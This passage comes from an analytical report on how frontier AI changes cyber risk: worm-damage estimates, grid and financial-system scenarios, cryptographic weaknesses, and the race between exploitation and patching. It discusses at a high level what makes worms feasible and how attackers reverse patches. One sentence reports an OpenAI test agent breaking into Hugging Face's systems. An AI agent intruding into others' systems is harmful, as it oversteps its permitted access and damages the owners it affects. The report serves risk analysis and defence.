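The third figure appears to be an arithmetic error, because 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion. The first two are probably too high, because a worm slows down as it runs out of new computers to infect, and damage does not grow in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage. GovAI settles on a worst case of about $100 billion, a fifth of its yearly baseline for all cybercrime.

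A worm would now have to be more sophisticated to do that much damage. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 computer that WannaCry had infected, and modern security software looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious code. EternalBlue alone gave an attacker full control, but an attacker today would probably need to combine three or four exploits. GovAI therefore treats about $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage from a present-day worm.

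### What AI could add

GovAI argues that the main bottleneck for such worms is what it calls an elite exploit, which needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run code remotely with administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. Brokers who sell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for one. If individual hackers could make them, so many would be for sale that prices would collapse.

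The study's main scenario assumes that AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone and full-time for three months, develop elite exploits. It also assumes that the model is open-weight and has no safeguards. To estimate the effect, GovAI divides possible attackers into five groups. The chance that a group launches a worm in a given year is its ability multiplied by its willingness. The chance of at least one attack from any group is:

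> P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss. The table uses the GovAI researchers' own middle estimates, assuming no further AI progress, and its last column is the product of the other three.

| Group | Can develop an elite exploit | Can build the rest of the worm | At least one member is willing | Chance of attack per year |
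|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal gangs | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

The groups most able to launch a worm are the least willing, and the combined chance of any group launching one is only about 4.2% a year. If AI raised the individual professionals' chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changed nothing else, their chance of launching an attack would rise to 1.7% and the combined chance to 5.8%. If it also raised their chance of building the rest of the worm from 8% to 50%, the combined chance would rise to about 14%. Most of the added risk therefore comes from a model that helps with both tasks. Such a model seems likely, because both tasks are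 largely programming.

Estimates disagree in large part over whether criminal gangs would be willing to release a worm. The GovAI researchers put the chance that at least one gang or similar team would be willing to do so at 4%, while the median expert in their survey said 60% and the median forecaster 90%. If every such team had an elite exploit, the yearly chance of a worm from this group would be 1.3% using the researchers' figures and 45% using the forecasters' medians.

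The history of cybercrime gives some support to the lower figure. A gang that releases a worm attracts a lot of attention and has thousands of small ransoms to negotiate. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in a targeted attack. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million computers, never used it for a major attack because it had become too conspicuous. But worms are hard to control, so a gang could cause a global disaster without wanting to. Some of the teams in this group are also terrorists rather than criminals.

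### The survey's results

GovAI ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. Twenty-one people answered the first wave, in July and August 2025, and 17 answered the second, in December 2025 and January 2026. Thirteen in each wave were superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments. The rest were cybersecurity experts, eight in the first wave and only four in the second.

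Under the AI scenario, the model's expected yearly damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion. The model covers only the first worm because later attacks would depend on the response to it: companies might improve their security, or other attackers might imitate it. When respondents estimated the risk directly, without the model, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage reached tens of billions of dollars, two to five times the estimate without the AI improvement. The estimate without the improvement must therefore have been at least several billion dollars, well above the historical average of about $1 billion.

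An extra $1 billion to $10 billion a year would barely change average losses, but nearly all of it would come from rare years with enormous damage. The sample was small, the GovAI team recruited experts partly because they were easy to reach, and respondents could not discuss their answers with one another. The results are good enough to tell whether the added risk is in the millions, billions or hundreds of billions of dollars, but too imprecise to distinguish $3 billion from $6 billion.

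The survey also predates Claude Mythos Preview. Frontier models were then good at finding flaws but weak at writing exploits, and GovAI says Mythos is dramatically better at writing them. The median expert had expected AI to reach the scenario's threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. The GovAI researchers now consider both dates conservative. In July 2026 they did not think AI had met the threshold, because no version of Mythos without strong safeguards was public, but they found it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of similar ability would meet it.

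GLM-5.3, which has weak safeguards, came close to being such a model later that summer, so the GovAI scenario is much less hypothetical than it was when the survey began. This doesn't show that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use the model to make an elite exploit, because most working exploits affect far fewer systems or give an attacker less control than an elite exploit does. Testing that would require giving such hackers the model and three months to work.

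### How far defence could offset the risk

The estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion assumes that AI does nothing for defenders. GovAI covers AI's effect on defence in a separate chapter. AI helps both sides find flaws, helps attackers write exploits, and helps software makers write patches, but it does less to get users to install those patches. The researchers therefore expect a more capable model to raise the risk of worms for the first two weeks to three months. After six to twelve months, defenders should start to benefit as versions that software makers have checked with AI replace older ones.

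If the extra risk from a single model lasted only three months, the added damage would be about a quarter of the yearly estimate, or $250 million to $2.5 billion. But if a much better model arrived every few months, a new period of extra risk could begin before the last one had ended.

Shared software also makes it possible to protect many organisations at once. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to EternalBlue before March 2017, and a single company's patch could protect them all. Defenders gain more if they tend to find the same flaws as attackers, because each fix then removes a flaw that attackers could have used. GovAI is unsure how large this overlap will be, since people will use different models and give them different instructions.

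Defenders have successfully adapted to widespread attacks before. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers released many worms, including ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million computers. Microsoft responded with regular patches and email filtering. When it changed the default update settings in Windows XP in 2004, the share of users who were up to date rose from 5% to 90%. Amateurs have not launched a major worm since. But adapting took several years, and hackers kept releasing worms in the meantime.

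The GovAI model also leaves out several ways an attacker might succeed without an elite exploit, which suggests that the estimate is too low. A worm could combine several weaker exploits, spread through popular websites, or rewrite its own code to avoid detection. Less capable AI may be enough for some of these.

### What a national blackout would take

Attacks on electricity grids are another common fear, but they have a different kind of bottleneck. In GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 700 million person-days without power, roughly 10,000 times the total from the worst recorded cyberattack on a grid (about 70,000 person-days).

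Attackers could try to cause a week-long national blackout by destroying essential grid equipment, or by starting a blackout that spreads and then stopping operators from restoring power. Van der Merwe found no single technical step that would make either possible. An attacker would need many different skills and would have to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The makers of a worm need only one exploit that works everywhere, because the worm then spreads by itself. Better exploit-writing could therefore suddenly raise the risk of worms while making little difference to the risk of such a blackout.

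AI that enabled less skilled attackers to cause a $100 billion blackout would probably create worse dangers elsewhere first. The most capable states may already be able to cause one, but outside a war they have good reason to fear retaliation. GovAI concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards against it. Attacks causing $10 billion of damage look considerably easier and may be a more useful warning level.

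An older scenario from Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge produced much larger losses. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports that it left 93 million people without power and cost as much as a trillion dollars. The GovAI figures imply a loss of about $1,000 per person for a week without power. At that rate, a trillion-dollar loss would mean the same 93 million people going without power for nearly 11 weeks, so the loss depends as much on how long a blackout lasts as on how many people it affects. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reported that a senior US energy official thought the threat was growing, but that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

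### How an attack could spread through finance

Banks depend on one another more directly than most businesses do. Suppose bank A owes bank B $50 million, and bank B needs that money to pay bank C. If an attack stops A from sending payments, B must borrow the money or pay C late, even though neither B nor C was attacked. Banks also rely on a few central systems for clearing, which works out who owes what to whom, and settlement, which completes the transfers. If one of these systems stops, the banks that use it may have no alternative.

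The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, explains why AI could make this kind of spread more likely in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Most past cyber incidents in finance affected only one institution because attacks rarely succeeded, seldom happened at the same time, and were expensive to coordinate. Cheap automated attacks could change all three conditions. Financial firms also often use similar technology, so one flaw could expose many of them.

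The ESRB distinguishes systematic risk, in which attackers hit many institutions independently, from systemic risk, in which the combined harm stops the financial system from working properly. Systematic risk can become systemic without any single large attack, because a system that can absorb two disrupted banks in a week may not be able to absorb twenty.

Loss of confidence can make an attack much more damaging. In the mildest of the ESRB's three scenarios, criminals attack small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Banks' direct losses are mostly minor, and only one bank fails. But customers move their deposits to larger banks because they think smaller ones, which can afford less protection, might be next. Credit-rating agencies then downgrade the smaller banks, which drives away more money.

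In the most severe scenario, a state uses a frontier model to break into payment and settlement systems and disrupt them all at once, while spreading false information to frighten the public. The state also leaks the model so that criminals can launch their own attacks. This would be a deliberate version of what happened in 2017, but with a tool that can keep producing new exploits instead of a fixed set that defenders can patch against.

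The ESRB's scenarios explain how an attack could spread, but they are not evidence of how likely such an attack is, and the ESRB gives no probabilities or loss estimates. Its information ends on 1 June 2026, when developers were still restricting access to the strongest cyber models. Capable open-weight models have since made those restrictions less effective.

Defenders can also disrupt many organisations at once by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies alone more than $5 billion. If financial firms have to install fixes faster and with less testing because of AI, such accidents could become more common, and some of the losses caused by AI would come from attempts to prevent attacks.

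The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis, has given a similar warning. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk, which could undermine confidence across the whole financial system (FSB, 2026). Faster attacks leave firms less time to respond, and cheaper ones can hit more firms, so either change makes it more likely that several firms will be in trouble at once.

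*Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that Bailey saw a particular danger in the financial system's dependence on a few outside suppliers. He asked firms to prepare for several of them failing at the same time, and to make sure they could rebuild important systems from blank machines. In the worst case described in Britain's National Risk Register, attackers overwrite the data on financial firms' hard drives, and recovery could take years. People might withdraw their money because they no longer trust the balances in their accounts. When the letter came out, though, attackers had not widely exploited the many flaws that software makers had recently disclosed. Like the ESRB report, the letter gives reason to prepare for a severe loss but little evidence that one has become likely.

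### Weaknesses in cryptography

A flaw in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and proves who sent it, could expose even more organisations than a flaw in Windows. Banks, websites, phones and software updates all rely on the same few standard methods. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the companies said they had found weaknesses in cryptography and reported them to the US government. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings, they said, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

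A real weakness in a cryptographic method can be harmless. Suppose the fastest way to break a cipher is to try 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and an attacker can test a billion billion keys a second. Trying them all would take about 11 trillion years. If a major mathematical discovery cut the number to 2¹⁰⁰, the search would still take about 40,000 years. If another discovery cut it to 2⁶⁰, the search would take about a second. This is an extreme threshold effect, because the risk to users hardly changes until one more discovery makes the cipher useless.

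It would be hard to adapt gradually if a widely used cryptographic method were broken. The maker of a faulty program can usually fix it with one patch, but a broken method has to be replaced in every product that uses it, and two computers can switch only when both support the new method. Old devices may never get it. Attackers could also read encrypted messages they had already recorded, and no update could make those messages secret again. Computers use cryptography to check that an update comes from the software's maker, so some weaknesses could let attackers send out fake patches.

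Organisations can start replacing a cryptographic method early only if they know it is at risk, but publishing the details could also help attackers. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency asked the companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies' joint statement did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. The EternalBlue exploit stayed secret for at least five years before it leaked. If open-weight models can reproduce the new findings after their usual delay of four to seven months, secrecy will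 give organisations far less than five years to replace methods built into nearly everything they use.

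## The race between exploitation and repair

Extra time to replace a weak cipher or a faulty program helps only the organisations that use that time to replace it. Adaptation is everything defenders do that lowers losses at a given level of attacker capability: finding flaws before attackers do, installing patches, noticing intruders, recovering from attacks and writing safer code. If defenders adapt as fast as attackers improve, losses need not rise.

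### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time between a usable exploit appearing and an organisation applying the fix. If criminals have a working exploit 30 days after a flaw becomes public, and a firm installs the patch after 40 days, the window is 10 days. If AI helps the criminals write the exploit in 2 days, the window grows to 38 days, although the firm is no slower than before. If the firm then cuts its patching time to 10 days, the window shrinks to 8 days, less than the original 10.

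Criminals who wait for flaws to become public can gain at most two more days in this example, but attackers who find a flaw themselves can start before a patch exists. If they have an exploit a week before the patch comes out, even a firm that installs the patch within the hour has to rely on its other defences for that week.

### How fast each side moves

Google's researchers estimate how long after a patch's release attackers first exploit the flaw. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their averages as 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and minus 7 days in 2025. The negative numbers mean that exploitation began, on average, before the patch was available. A few flaws exploited long before their patches can make the average negative, so the typical exploited flaw may not be a zero-day. For example, if attackers exploited four flaws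 10 days after their patches and a fifth 75 days before its patch, the average would be minus 7 days. The estimate also leaves out the great majority of flaws, which nobody is known to have exploited.

The US cyber defence agency, CISA, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time for a flaw to enter the catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. Rapid7 sells security products, and a flaw's listing date depends partly on how quickly officials confirm an attack. Still, these figures point in the same direction as Google's.

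Defenders got slower over the same period. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year* summarises telecoms company Verizon's annual breach report, which covers more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier.

Much of the patching data came from the security company Qualys. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) attributes the decline to the amount of work rather than a lack of effort. Qualys counts instances, so one flaw on 1,000 computers is 1,000 instances. Its median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9 days, but the number of instances linked to the catalogue grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. The 9-day median is much shorter than Verizon's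 43 days, probably because a flaw isn't fully patched until an organisation has fixed it on its slowest machines.

Organisations also patched 63.7 million instances before CISA had listed the flaws, 30% more than in the previous year, but the total number of instances grew faster, so the share patched this early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi concludes that no amount of extra staff will close the gap and that firms need automatic patching. Qualys sells tools for that, and some of the growth in instances may come from Qualys scanning more computers. The share still open after 28 days is better evidence, since a larger customer base would not by itself raise it.

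AI was probably not the main cause of these changes. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute them more to firms' growing inability to keep up with patching than to AI-assisted exploitation. Their data end in October 2025, about six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so defenders were already falling behind when the strongest models arrived.

Firms that patch too late can still limit the damage by catching intruders early. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for financial supervisors, cites an estimate that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others on the network. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw that year. Victims noticed 52% of these intrusions themselves, up from 43%, but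 the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11.

AI can speed up the investigation of a breach. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used AI to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days after an OpenAI test agent broke into its systems in July 2026. But recovery has become harder because ransomware gangs increasingly also attack backups. Kutscher advises firms to keep backups separate from their main network, which helps regardless of which flaw the attackers used.

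### A sudden jump and a gradual rise

The speed of an increase in attackers' capability can matter as much as its size. Suppose attackers' capability rises by 12 units in total, and defenders can close 1 unit of the resulting gap a month. The table shows the gap remaining at the end of selected months.

| End of month | 12 units at once | 2 units a month for six months | 1 unit a month for a year |
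|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over all 12 months | 66 | 36 | 0 |

If each unit of gap causes the same loss each month, the jump does almost twice as much harm as the six-month rise, and the slowest rise does none. The jump and the six-month rise leave identical gaps from month 6, so all of the jump's extra harm comes in the first five months. If only gaps above 6 units caused losses, the jump would cause five months of losses and the six-month rise would cause none.

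A gradual rise in capability is safe only if defenders keep pace. If capability rose by 2 units a month for a year, no single model would look like a disaster, but defenders would end the year 12 units behind. The month-end gaps would sum to 78, more than after the jump.

Defenders may also work faster after a shock. If the 12-unit jump alarmed them into closing 2 units a month, the gaps would sum to 30, less than the 36 from the six-month rise at the normal pace. Early access to a model has a similar effect. If defenders had it three months before attackers and closed 1 unit in each of those months, the gaps after attackers got it would sum to 36 instead of 66. This is the reasoning behind programmes such as Project Glasswing. The benefit depends on defenders repairing flaws in those three months, not just listing them.

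### The repair workload

The number of known software flaws has grown quickly. BIS counted about seven new critical CVEs (those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity) a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and BIS warns that CVE counts also grow with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch found a rise in CVEs at other software makers too.

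Microsoft's monthly updates show how much further the increase has gone. In April 2026 it fixed 165 flaws, which CyberScoop's *Microsoft drops its second-largest monthly batch of defects on record* treated as remarkable. It fixed 973 in September, according to Cisco Talos' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for September 2026* (2026), and 1,413 in October. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*, reports 1,093 in November, compared with about 100 a month a year earlier. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. Also in November, one Chrome release fixed 213 flaws and Adobe patched at least 110.

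The number of flaws that attackers are known to exploit has not grown with the number disclosed. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts 5,552 Microsoft flaws up to the end of November, 4.7 times as many as in 2025, but only 21 exploited, compared with 23 the year before. Krebs reports about 95,000 new CVEs across all software makers in 2026 and 217 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, or roughly one addition for every 440 CVEs. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told CyberScoop that AI is turning up more flaws but not more of the ones that matter.

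That conclusion may be too reassuring. Only one of the flaws Microsoft fixed in November was under attack when the patches came out. In *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, Otto (2026) quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from researchers. Childs thinks attackers are using fewer zero-days but not attacking less, because AI is better at reversing patches than at finding flaws in software whose source code is secret. Attackers reverse a patch by comparing the program before and after the fix, which shows them where the flaw was. A count of flaws already under attack on patch day would miss attacks that start this way.

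Windows users usually install one monthly package, whether it repairs 50 flaws or 700. Most of the extra work from additional fixes falls on the software's makers and on organisations that test each package before installing it, since a package with more changes can go wrong in more ways. The hardest patches are often for other products. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs that 44% of this year's exploited flaws are in tools for managing computers remotely or in edge devices, such as the routers and gateways that connect a firm to the internet.

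### Whether flaws run out

Whether the surge in repairs lasts depends on how many flaws remain and how fast programmers add new ones. Suppose a program contains 500 flaws. Each month its developers find and fix 2% of those present, which is 10, and add 10 new ones, so the total stays the same. AI then raises the share they find and fix to 20% a month. They fix 100 in the first month, but fewer each month after that as flaws become scarcer. After a year about 80 flaws remain, and in the long run there are 50. The developers are then fixing 10 a month again, but attackers have only a tenth as many flaws to find.

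If AI also led the developers to write more code and add 20 flaws a month, the total would settle at 100, a fifth of the original number, because they would find flaws ten times as fast but add them only twice as fast. The total would be higher than before AI only if new flaws increased by a larger factor than discovery did.

BIS considers it an open question whether fixes will stay at their new level or fall as developers clear the backlog. Firefox's November release fixed almost 100 CVEs, far fewer than the 423 flaws its developers fixed in April. That comparison is weak because one CVE can cover several flaws and a month can include several releases. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, but two months are too few to show a trend. Mythos Preview found only one flaw in the curl program, which is better evidence that flaws can become scarce.

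Better models may also find flaws that earlier ones missed, as GPT-6 Astra did, so a program with no known flaws today may have some next year. Crisanto and colleagues cite a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview reportedly found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, even though many people had already looked for flaws there.

New code could add vulnerabilities as old ones are fixed. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from a Washington think tank, cites experts who warn that AI-generated code introduces new vulnerabilities more than 10% of the time. If developers check that code before release with a model at least as good as the attackers' models, they can keep most of the new flaws from reaching users. Old programs that rarely change can become steadily safer without such checks, as long as someone maintains them.

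### How the balance changes as both sides improve

An advance that helps attackers and defenders equally can still change who wins. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe model attacks through software flaws and find that more effort on both sides favours attackers when effort is low and defenders when it is high.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find the same share of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 10%, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders have fixed about one of those, leaving about 9. If each side finds 90%, attackers find 90 and defenders have fixed about 81 of those, which also leaves about 9.

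These figures assume that everyone installs the fixes. The table's last column assumes that only 65% of computers have each available fix, which matches Qualys's figure for known-exploited flaws after 28 days.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs fixes | Usable flaws on an average computer if 65% install each fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 34 |
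| 90% | 9 | 37 |
| 99% | 1 | 35 |

The number of usable flaws rises at first, then falls almost to zero if everyone installs fixes but stays high if only 65% do. Better models for both attackers and defenders would therefore eventually make an organisation that patches quickly much safer, but leave one that patches slowly worse off than before. Small firms in particular often patch slowly.

Defenders also need to be very thorough. When each side finds 99% of the flaws and everyone installs the fixes, there is still a 63% chance that attackers have a usable flaw, the same as when each side finds 1%. The chance falls to about 10% only when each side finds 99.9%. These figures often overstate the risk to defenders, because many attacks require several flaws at once and the two sides may find mostly the same flaws.

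The maker of closed-source software has another advantage, because it can read the source code while outsiders have only the finished program, which is much harder to understand. If a program has 100 flaws and the maker finds and fixes 90, attackers who can find 30% of flaws are left with 3 they can use, instead of the 9 they would have if they could also find 90%. This advantage could shrink as models get better at analysing finished programs, and it doesn't exist for open-source software, which anyone can read. Open-source projects may have more people looking for flaws on their behalf, but they often have few people to repair them.

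### Software with proofs

Defenders would not have to find every flaw of a given kind if they could prove that a program has none. In formal verification, programmers write down exactly what the program must never do, such as read another program's memory. They then write a mathematical proof that it can't happen for any input the proof covers, and a computer checks every step. Testing shows only that a program behaved correctly on the inputs someone tried, so an attacker can look for a harmful input that nobody tried. If a proof covers all inputs, no input can make the program do what the proof rules out.

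Few programs have been formally proved correct because the proofs take so much labor. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core that controls access to the hardware), covered about 8,700 lines of code and took around 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, and its developers would need to revise the proof whenever they changed the code. AI could greatly reduce this work because the proof checker rejects mistakes automatically. A model can try thousands of wrong proofs without harm, and people don't have to read the one that works.

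People who rely on a proof about software still have to read the statement of what it proves. A proof that a program never corrupts memory doesn't show that the program asks for a password before deleting files. Proofs also rest on assumptions, for example that the processor works as its maker describes. Even flawless software wouldn't stop most intrusions from starting, because exploited flaws were the way in for only 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data. If an employee gives a caller a password, the caller can log in to a verified program as easily as any other. Verification could still prevent some of the damage, since intruders often need further flaws to gain more control.

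### Why attackers may lead for now

CSIS argues that AI can favour defenders if governments and companies deploy it widely and quickly. It expects "severe vulnerability" before then, and says the best results with defensive AI still come mostly from controlled tests and pilot projects. An attacker can start using a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital may need a budget, a contract and permission to let the model change important systems before it can use the same model for defence.

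Repair also takes longer than discovery. Crisanto and colleagues note Anthropic's initial report that more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. That report came soon after the model found them, so they may have been patched since. But it shows that a model can quickly give maintainers more confirmed flaws than they can repair, and each one is a danger if somebody else finds it before it is patched.

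Writing a fix probably takes less time than the rest of the repair. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is worse at creating patches than at exploiting flaws. The published BountyBench results suggest the opposite, because the best scores were higher for fixing flaws than for exploiting them. But those results are old, and the agents worked on isolated tasks, where a fix has to pass a set of tests. A maintainer also has to be sure the fix won't break any programs that depend on the code, and users then have to install it.

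Each patch can also help attackers, since it shows them where the flaw was. In a November report, Google described hackers using language models to reverse-engineer patches. GLM-5.3 could already do this with Firefox's fixes. Publishing a fix for a flaw that no attacker knew about protects everyone who installs it, but probably puts those who delay in more danger than if nobody had found the flaw. The record number of patches in 2026 may therefore have widened the gap in security between organisations that patch quickly and those that patch slowly.

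Incentives may make the delay worse. BIS points out that when many institutions share the same code, whoever finds and reports a flaw gets only a small part of the benefit. Each institution has reason to leave the work to others, so together they spend too little on it. Most bug bounty programmes, through which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have been cutting their payments since AI made flaws easier to find. Lower payments may be sensible for an overwhelmed company, but they also make selling a flaw on the black market more attractive.

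### The cost of hurried patching

Patching faster also carries a risk, because a patch can break the system it is meant to protect. Suppose an attack would cost a firm $1 million, and attackers are using a flaw so widely that the firm has a 0.1% chance of being attacked each day it leaves the flaw unpatched. Waiting costs the firm $1,000 a day on average, or $10,000 over ten days. Testing the patch for those ten days would reduce the chance of a $200,000 outage from 2% to 0.5%, which is worth only $3,000, so the firm should install the patch immediately. If the daily chance of an attack were 0.01%, the ten-day wait would cost $1,000, and the firm should test first.

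If AI makes more flaws dangerous within days, firms should install more patches immediately, without testing them first. A firm that did this with 20 patches a year would lose an average of $80,000 a year to outages, compared with $20,000 if it tested them all. Better attack tools would therefore cost the firm an extra $60,000 a year even if nobody attacked it.

A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected the explanations for the Associated Press. The main ones were:

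| Date | Organisation | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools worldwide | Failure in a server upgrade, from a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights grounded across the US for over four hours | Malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed payments | Software bug affecting internal hardware |
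| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | Internal update |
| 17 November | NSA | Internal network for classified information | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

Only the NSA outage has a stated link to flaws that AI had found. In October, AI helped uncover serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and its maintainers issued emergency fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after organisations installed these fixes, and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who gave the same explanation. The agency mentioned routine maintenance, which is consistent with this explanation because maintenance often includes patching.

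Microsoft denied that AI or AI agents had caused its outage, but did not explain what the faulty network fix was for, so it could have been a security fix or an ordinary improvement. The evidence for the other outages is no stronger, and large organisations had outages like these long before AI could find flaws.

Officials told Congress on 18 November that they had no sign of an attack. They tied the disruptions to routine maintenance and patching (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious*), and also blamed ageing infrastructure and new AI capabilities (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). They seem to have been speaking about the outages in general, so their testimony doesn't show that hurried patching caused any particular outage except the NSA's.

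Regulators still want faster patching. CISA gave US federal agencies until the end of November to fix the one Microsoft flaw under attack that month (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*). That was about 20 days, less than half the 43-day median in Verizon's data. Crisanto and colleagues found that financial supervisors in several countries increasingly consider scheduled patching too slow. They also cite a proposal from the Institute of International Finance, a banking industry group, that supervisors and firms should accept more planned downtime as a sign of good security. Closing a banking app for an hour on a Sunday night inconveniences some customers, but the bank can choose the time and prepare a way to undo the change.

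Coordination might also reduce accidents. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, said the administration would ask companies to share more information about large patches before they take effect. Advance notice would give airlines and banks time to test their systems and let them avoid making other major changes on the same day. But anyone who obtained the details early could work out the flaw before a fix was available, so the details would have to be kept secret.

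## Which organisations and sectors adapt slowly

An economy's average patching time is a poor measure of its risk. Suppose 1,000 firms take 20 days on average to install a patch, and attackers need 30 days to write an exploit. If every firm takes exactly 20 days, none is exposed. If 800 firms take 5 days and 200 take 80, the average is still 20 days, but each of the 200 slow firms is exposed for 50 days, a total of 10,000 firm-days. If the fast firms then cut their time to 1 day, the average falls to about 17 days, but the total exposure stays the same. If the slow firms instead halve their time to 40 days, the total falls to 2,000 firm-days.

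Well-defended firms are also at risk when they depend on weaker ones. Suppose a carmaker with excellent security has 50 essential suppliers, each with a 2% chance a year of an attack that stops its deliveries. If the attacks are independent, the carmaker has a 64% chance each year that an attack will stop deliveries from at least one supplier.

Software passes weaknesses along in a similar way. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, give the example of Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in a free encryption program called OpenSSL. Users of the affected web servers and browsers could upgrade quickly. But makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had built the same web servers into their products, so customers waited weeks for an update, or never got one if the maker had gone out of business.

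Britain's NCSC forecast in May 2025 that by 2027 there would almost certainly be a digital divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that don't. One would expect such a divide if better models eventually make organisations that patch quickly safer and those that patch slowly worse off. The divide can also exist within a single organisation, such as a hospital with up-to-date laptops and a 15-year-old scanner.

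### The trailing-edge argument

Murphy and Stone call organisations "trailing-edge" if they spend little on security, depend on old software and patch slowly. They think most organisations won't respond to a growing threat in time, whereas people debating whether AI favours attack or defence usually assume that defenders will respond. Murphy and Stone argue that many organisations have spent little because criminals had little reason to attack them, that AI makes attacks cheap enough to change this, and that these organisations will invest only after they have suffered damage. Their losses could then rise steeply even while the best-defended firms became safer.

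Many British firms do little to protect themselves from cyberattacks. According to government figures from 2025, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor login (which requires a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19% had trained any staff in security during the past year.

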